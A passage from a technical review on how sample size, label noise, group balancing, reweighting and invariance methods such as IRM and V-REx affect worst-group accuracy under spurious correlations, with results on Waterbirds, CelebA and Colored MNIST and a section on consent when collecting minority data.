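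Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analysed how many examples such a comparison needs. In their model, each input is a list of d numbers that can be separated into k core directions and d−k spurious ones. Each of E domains supplies m examples. (They write n for m.) The goal is to find the core directions, and the error is the squared distance between the estimated and true sets of directions. If the domains differ enough, the lowest achievable error is proportional to

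k(d−k) / (mE)

Since mE is the total number of examples, two domains with 1,000 examples each would do as well as 20 domains with 100 each, if both sets are diverse enough.

The diversity condition determines how many domains are needed. For each domain, let μ be the list of numbers describing how the spurious features change with the label. The differences between the domains' μ values must together cover every spurious direction. E domains supply at most E−1 independent differences, so with d features, k of them core, covering every direction takes at least d−k+1 domains. For 20 features, 4 of them core, that is 17 domains. Fewer may be enough when the spurious features have a simpler structure, and the simulations used four. But if μ is the same in every domain, the core directions can't be identified even with unlimited data.

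The size of the differences matters as well. Let s be the largest typical difference between domains in any spurious feature, which Zhou and colleagues call γ. If all spurious directions vary by about this much, the critical number of examples per domain is proportional to

k(d−k) / (E s²)

Halving s therefore quadruples the data required. With far fewer samples than the critical number, no method can guarantee an accurate answer. In the simulations, increasing s from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of core features found from 20%, no better than guessing, to 100%.

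These formulas apply to a linear model with normally distributed features, and they leave out constants that a team would need to calculate a sample size. The methods that need the least data may be too slow to use. In the simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as an exhaustive search.

The results on photographs are less clear. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training rose from 68% in a "low diversity" setting to 84% in a "high diversity" setting. But the high-diversity setting also removed the spurious correlation that the domains had shared, so a better mix of groups may explain the improvement.

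Finding the core features is a different problem from performing well on an unseen domain. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) studies how many training domains are needed to perform well on an unseen one, and finds that a few can be enough if the domains are similar. *Rural Readiness* (2026) treats the number of domains and the number of labeled examples as separate requirements. In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) derives a rule in which the number of examples needed per domain falls as the number of domains grows, but never below a fixed minimum. The rule comes from an upper bound on error but leaves out a positive term, so meeting it doesn't guarantee the stated accuracy.

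### Consent and the burden on small groups

When the minority examples are people's records, a team may be unable to get more of them with reasonable effort. Shen and colleagues note that sharing data between medical institutions takes years of planning. People may also need to consent to the new use, because agreeing to treatment is not the same as agreeing to have their records train a classifier, and consent to an earlier study may not cover it. If half of those asked decline, getting 10 new examples takes 20 requests. The people who agree may also differ from those who don't.

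Targeted collection also burdens small groups more heavily. If a team wants equal numbers from a group that makes up 1% of the population and from everyone else, each member of the small group is 99 times as likely to be asked for data. A hospital with three Asian patients can't supply data on ten more without waiting for new patients or looking elsewhere. Publishing results for so few people could reveal an individual's diagnosis or outcome.

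People asked for data should know what it will be used for and how uncertain the benefit is. In the study by Tan and colleagues, extra data sometimes made predictions worse for the group it was meant to help. This is a good reason to check existing labels, within the limits of the consent already given, before asking people for more data. People should also be able to withdraw. With only ten minority examples, each withdrawal removes a tenth of the sample, so the collection plan needs to allow for withdrawals without pressuring anyone to stay.

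## Reweighting, discarding data and invariance methods compared with collecting more

Without collecting more data, a team can also discard majority examples, give minority examples more weight, or penalise patterns that vary between sources. With correct labels, the first two methods can lower minority error as much as collecting much more data. But both require knowing which examples belong to the minority, and even a low rate of wrong labels makes those examples hard to identify.

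### Discarding majority examples

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues randomly cut every group to the size of the smallest and trained in the ordinary way on the examples that remained. On CelebA, this left 1,387 portraits in each of the four groups, 3.4% of the training set in total. A large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model. Their average errors were nearly equal, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Larger models had lower worst-group error on the balanced subsets but higher worst-group error with reweighting.

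Which examples a team discards can matter more than how many. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) compared ordinary training on a full dataset, a random 10% of it, and 10% chosen by the paper's own method. The table gives worst-group accuracy. MetaShift and UrbanCars-B are two more image datasets with spurious correlations.

| Dataset | Random 10% | All the data | Chosen 10% |
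|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.2% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits (γ = 0.995) | 1.8% | 56.6% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 66.0% | 73.2% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B | 51.1% | 66.0% | 84.3% |

The first two columns show that ten times as much same-mix data raised worst-group accuracy on every dataset, by 7 to 55 points. Fewer training updates on the smaller sets may account for part of the difference. The last column shows that a well-chosen tenth of the data gave even higher worst-group accuracy, although average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

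The selection method needs no group labels. It first trains a network while giving more weight, after each epoch, to the examples with the lowest loss, so on Waterbirds the network learns the background. A second network trains with the first one's predictions added to its own, which pushes it to learn what the first one missed. An example's average loss in the first run measures how hard its background is to learn, and its average loss in the second measures how hard its bird is to learn. The method keeps the examples with hard backgrounds, which are mostly minority examples, and fills any remaining places based on how hard the bird is to learn. A random group-balanced 10% of Waterbirds, chosen using group labels, did slightly better, at 92.7%.

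The memorisation count explains how both more data and less data can help. On the full training set, the background classifier must memorise n(1−2η)(1−γ−ε) more examples than the core classifier. Cutting the majority to the size of the minority leaves 2n(1−γ) examples, half of them minority. If the team knows the true groups, the difference becomes

n(1−γ)(1−2η)(1−2ε)

This is positive whenever ε and η are below one half. With clean labels and ε = 3%, the running example gives −20 on all 1,000 examples and +9.4 on the balanced 20. Doubling n doubles both numbers, so more data with the same mix strengthens the preference for the background in the unbalanced set and for the bird in the balanced one. A team that discards majority examples still benefits from collecting more data, because its balanced subset grows with the number of minority examples.

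Balancing raises the overall error on the original mix. In the earlier model of graded evidence, with ε = 3% and unlimited data, it cuts the minority error from 25% to 3% but raises the overall error from 0.35% to 3%. Training on a small balanced set also depends on features learned elsewhere. The balanced Waterbirds subset used by Sagawa and colleagues had only about 220 images, but a pretrained network had already turned each image into useful features. Twenty photographs would be far too few to train an image network from random weights.

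### Outliers that move the boundary

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation based on outliers. A max-margin boundary lies halfway between the closest points of the regions spanned by the two classes. A larger sample usually contains more extreme examples, so the larger class shifts the boundary towards the smaller one.

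Suppose a single feature has a normal distribution in each class, with 990 examples of one class and 10 of the other. On average, the most extreme of the 990 lies 3.2 standard deviations from its class mean, and the most extreme of the 10 lies 1.5 from its own. The boundary is therefore about 0.85 standard deviations too close to the rare class. With 10 examples of each class, it is in the right place on average, though it varies more from sample to sample.

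If the classes are equal in size but the groups are not, the boundary tilts towards the spurious feature. Let M(k) be the typical distance of the most extreme of k examples from its group mean, with p examples in each majority group and m in each minority group. Let ψ be the distance by which the spurious attribute shifts a group's mean. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that if

M(p) − M(m) ≥ 2ψ + small corrections

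then, as p grows, ordinary training converges to the classifier it would learn with no minority examples at all. Discarding majority examples then lowers the worst-group error.

Discarding data makes no difference in the limit when the tails are bounded. In a uniform distribution, for example, both large and small groups contain examples close to the edge of the range, so M(p) − M(m) shrinks to zero as the groups grow. If this difference becomes negligible compared with ψ, ordinary training on all the data converges to the core classifier. With normal distributions and fixed group shares, collecting more data also shrinks the difference, but extremely slowly. In the example where the rare class is 1% of the data, the difference falls from 1.7 standard deviations at 1,000 examples to 1.0 at a million.

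The theorem applies only when reliance on the spurious feature is mild. In the paper's example with normal distributions, 10,000 examples in each majority group and 100 in each minority group guarantee the result only if the spurious weight is below about 12% of the core weight. The theory also assumes that a boundary can separate all the training examples by label. With few features, a single mislabeled example in the middle of the wrong class can make that impossible, so the theorem does not show whether discarding data helps under label noise.

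When Chaudhuri and colleagues retrained only a network's last layer on balanced data, worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were similar when they reduced each image to four summary features, whose distributions had visible tails. A linear classifier with four features can't memorise thousands of images, so memorisation alone does not explain the gains. Outliers may not explain them either, because balancing also stops the background from predicting the label.

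### Why weights lose their effect

Unlike discarding, reweighting loses its effect once the model fits every label. On a well-fitted example with score s, the logistic loss is about e^(−s). Giving both groups equal total weight in the running example means weighting each minority example 99 times as heavily as a majority example, and

99e^(−s) = e^(−(s − 4.6))

so the weight has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from the score. Scores keep growing during training, but this offset stays fixed. It is 46% of a score of 10 and only 4.6% of a score of 100. Discarding an example removes it from the problem altogether, so the effect lasts.

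But scores grow slowly, so weights still matter if training stops early or a strong penalty keeps the scores small. The same applies to the weights that Group DRO sets during training.

### Balancing by recorded label

Discarding data and reweighting both do harm if the team groups examples by background and recorded label. Most of the apparent minority group can then be mislabeled majority examples, and balancing gives that group half of the total weight.

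| η | Weight on true minority examples | Weight on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 4.2% | 46% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 49% |

Balancing a training set with 1% wrong labels thus has the same effect as raising its noise rate to 25%. At η = 0.25, correct labels outweigh wrong ones by only 51 to 49. With unlimited data, a classifier could still learn the right answer from this small margin, but with 1,000 examples, chance could easily reverse it.

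Errors in the recorded background do less damage. If the bird labels are correct and a share η of the backgrounds are wrong, the weight on true minority examples falls just as fast, so balancing stops helping, but the majority examples that enter the apparent minority group have correct labels. This fits the results in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) for methods that retrain only the last layer. In theory and in experiments, discarding and upweighting were both sensitive to errors in the group annotations, and at high error rates, worst-group accuracy approached that of ordinary training.

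Group DRO is especially vulnerable to wrong class labels because it concentrates on the group with the highest loss. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, the images recorded as waterbirds on land would be about 50 real waterbirds and 350 mislabeled landbirds. The model can lower its loss on that group by learning to call landbirds on land "waterbirds". If Jo and colleagues formed their groups from recorded labels, this would explain much of the fall in worst-group accuracy in their Group DRO experiments.

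Methods that infer the minority from training loss have the same weakness. Fazla and Hashemi's selection method would probably fail on the running example at η = 0.1. A 10% selection would take 100 examples, all from the 108 in the apparent minority group, so about 92 of the selected labels would be wrong. Fazla and Hashemi add no label noise in their main experiments, so those experiments do not test this prediction.

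### Weighting by similarity to clean minority examples

Jo and colleagues developed a method called POTER to avoid relying on loss. It uses optimal transport, the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another, and works in three steps:

1. Build a reference set from validation images with clean labels and known groups, mostly or entirely from the minority groups.
2. Within each recorded class, find the cheapest way to match the training images to the reference images, where the cost is the squared distance between features from a pretrained network. This gives each training image i a value fᵢ, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight.
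3. Give each image a weight proportional to exp(−fᵢ/τ), where τ controls how uneven the weights are, and train once in the ordinary way.

If a landbird on land is mislabeled "waterbird", it is compared with real waterbirds on land. Only the backgrounds match, so the image gets little weight. A waterbird on open water also gets little weight because its background does not match. On Waterbirds without added noise, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.3 for landbirds on land, where 1 means no change.

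The next table shows worst-group accuracy with symmetric noise in the training labels. AFR trains a network normally, then retrains its last layer with more weight on the examples the network did badly on. KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours.

| Method | Waterbirds, η = 0 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.3 | CelebA, η = 0 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
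| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 66.9% | 54.8% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 69.4% | 58.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 80.0% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 87.6% | 78.2% |

The gap between KNN-RAD and POTER widened when only the minority groups had noisy labels. As the minority noise rate rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. Correcting an image's label to match its neighbours makes the labels worse once most of those neighbours are mislabelled. At the 60% rate, POTER still reached 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA. Collecting more data with the same group mix at that rate would add more wrong minority labels than correct ones.

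The clean validation set may account for much of this success. On Waterbirds, it contains 133 waterbirds on land and 466 landbirds on water, two and a half times as many minority images as the training set. At 60% minority noise, only about 22 of the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set have correct labels. Comparing the method with a network trained directly on the 599 clean validation images would show how much the transport step adds. Clean minority images are scarce for a team with ten minority examples. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a representative validation set but leave open what happens when a group is missing from it.

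### Penalties on patterns that vary between sources

Invariance methods need to know which source each example came from, but not its group. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features whose relationship to the label is the same in every source. Let R_e(f) be the average loss of a classifier with score f in source e. The practical version of IRM minimises the sum over sources of

R_e(f) + λ(dR_e(k·f)/dk at k = 1)²

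where k rescales the scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when no small rescaling would lower the loss in any source.

Colored MNIST shows how this distinguishes colour from digit shape. Colour agrees with the recorded label 90% of the time in one training source and 80% in the other, so the best score for a colour differs between them, at ln 9 = 2.2 in the first and ln 4 = 1.4 in the second. Digit shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both sources, so the best score is ln 3 = 1.1 in each.

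V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation, compares the losses directly. It minimises

average of R_e + λ × variance of R_e across sources

Qiao and Low argue that both penalties also resist memorisation. For IRM, they treat a single example as if it were a whole source. Let s be its score towards the recorded label and p = 1/(1+e^(−s)) the probability assigned to that label. The IRM gradient is then the ordinary gradient multiplied by

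1 − 2λs(1−p)(1−sp)

At λ = 100, a typical strength, this factor is negative for values of p from just above 50% to about 78%, so training lowers the example's score in that range. Qiao and Low suggest that only patterns shared by most of the data can move examples past this range. The range disappears if λ is below about 4. The real penalty also depends on a source's average gradient, so examples within a source can offset each other, an effect the single-example formula leaves out.

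For V-REx with E sources and mean loss R̄, the gradient from source e is multiplied by

[1 + 2λ(R_e − R̄)]/E

Memorising an example lowers the loss only in its own source. At λ = 100, once that source's loss is more than 0.005 below the mean, the factor turns negative and training starts to undo the memorisation. But if a model has memorised every label in every source, its loss is almost zero everywhere, and so are both penalties. The penalties therefore make complete memorisation harder to reach but do not rule it out.

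V-REx can also penalise an ideal classifier when noise rates differ between sources. With perfect core features, the lowest achievable cross-entropy is 0.33 at η = 0.1 and 0.56 at η = 0.25. At λ = 100, the variance penalty on this classifier is 1.4, about three times its average loss of 0.44.

### A clear advantage on digits, none on photographs

On Colored MNIST, the invariance methods did much better than ordinary training once the labels were noisy. The table gives test accuracy, and its last column shows the share of wrong training labels that the model reproduced. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels.

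| Method | η = 0 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.25 | Wrong labels reproduced, η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.1% | 77.8% | 39.5% | 74.5% |
| Mixup | 97.3% | 82.3% | 24.7% | 77.7% |
| Group DRO | 97.3% | 84.5% | 48.3% | 54.5% |
| V-REx | 96.7% | 84.1% | 57.8% | 41.2% |
| IRM | 96.8% | 86.5% | 73.2% | 26.8% |

If the test labels were flipped at the same rate, as in the original design, a classifier that reads digits can score at most 75% at η = 0.25. IRM came close to this limit, but its results varied widely between trials, with a standard error of 9 points. When Qiao and Low trained for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, Group DRO memorised the wrong labels, as did ordinary training, while IRM and V-REx mostly did not.

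The advantage disappeared on photographs. On Waterbirds, with each of the four groups serving as a source, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training fell from 86.7% to 61.4% at η = 0.1. The other four methods scored between 56.9% and 61.9%, with IRM at 58.8% and V-REx at 59.2%. Qiao and Low also made a version with two sources, one with twice as many minority images as the other. V-REx scored 66.6% there and ordinary training 64.6%. On the equivalent version of CelebA, V-REx led by 4.5 points at η = 0.1 and trailed by 5 at η = 0.25.

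Under domain shift, IRM did slightly worse than ordinary training on all four image datasets at both noise rates. The difference was largest on photographs from wildlife cameras at new sites, where IRM scored 48.3% and ordinary training 52.1% at η = 0.1. Mixup had or tied for the highest average accuracy of the five methods in all these tests. *Noise-Aware Generalization* (2025) also found that label noise undermines domain-generalisation methods, and that methods designed for label noise can misclassify a change of domain as a wrong label. It proposes comparing examples across domains, where wrong labels are easier to detect than within a single domain, and reports gains of up to 12.5% over seven datasets.

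Qiao and Low suggest several reasons why results differ between digits and photographs. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps, so they have less time to memorise. The spurious feature may be no easier to learn than the core feature. The sources may also be too similar for the penalties to work. γ differs by 10 points between the two Colored MNIST sources but, judging by the group counts, by only about 3 points in the two-source Waterbirds and 0.6 in the two-source CelebA. Tuning also matters, and a wider search over settings might change the ranking, since their Group DRO scored 84.9% on clean Waterbirds, compared with 90.6% in the experiments by Jo and colleagues.

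The evidence that photographs cause less memorisation is weak. At η = 0.25, ordinary training reproduced 58.4% of the wrong labels on Waterbirds, compared with 74.5% on Colored MNIST. But its average test accuracy on Waterbirds was only 50.3%, and a classifier that guesses at random would reproduce half the wrong labels.

Accuracy that low also raises doubts about how the groups were formed. Qiao and Low do not say whether they assigned images to groups before or after flipping the labels. Their version of ordinary training draws equally from every source, so it balances the four groups in Waterbirds. If the groups were based on the flipped labels, 10% noise would put about 32% of the training weight on images with wrong labels. That could explain why average accuracy fell from 91.9% to 63.6% along with worst-group accuracy.

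Group balancing can't be the whole explanation, because the two-source version does not balance the groups and its average accuracy also fell, from 90.3% to 73.5%. Noise in the labels used to select or test the models may also have contributed. Until the cause is known, the 25-point fall in worst-group accuracy is a poor guide to how 10% noise would affect a model trained without balancing and tested on clean labels.

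### Size, noise and method together

None of these studies varies training-set size, label noise and training method together. Qiao and Low varied the size only with ordinary training on simulated data. Jo and colleagues varied noise and method on training sets of fixed size. Fazla and Hashemi compared sizes and selection methods without adding noise. Whether a method robust to wrong labels reduces the value of more data, or increases it by making better use of each new minority example, is therefore unknown.

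An experiment could compare these methods with collecting more data by training each one on nested subsets of one dataset, at several noise rates, with groups formed from recorded labels and a test set checked by experts. Any clean validation images that a method needs should count as part of its data. Otherwise, 599 checked minority images would count as extra data if they were added to the training set but not if they were used for validation.
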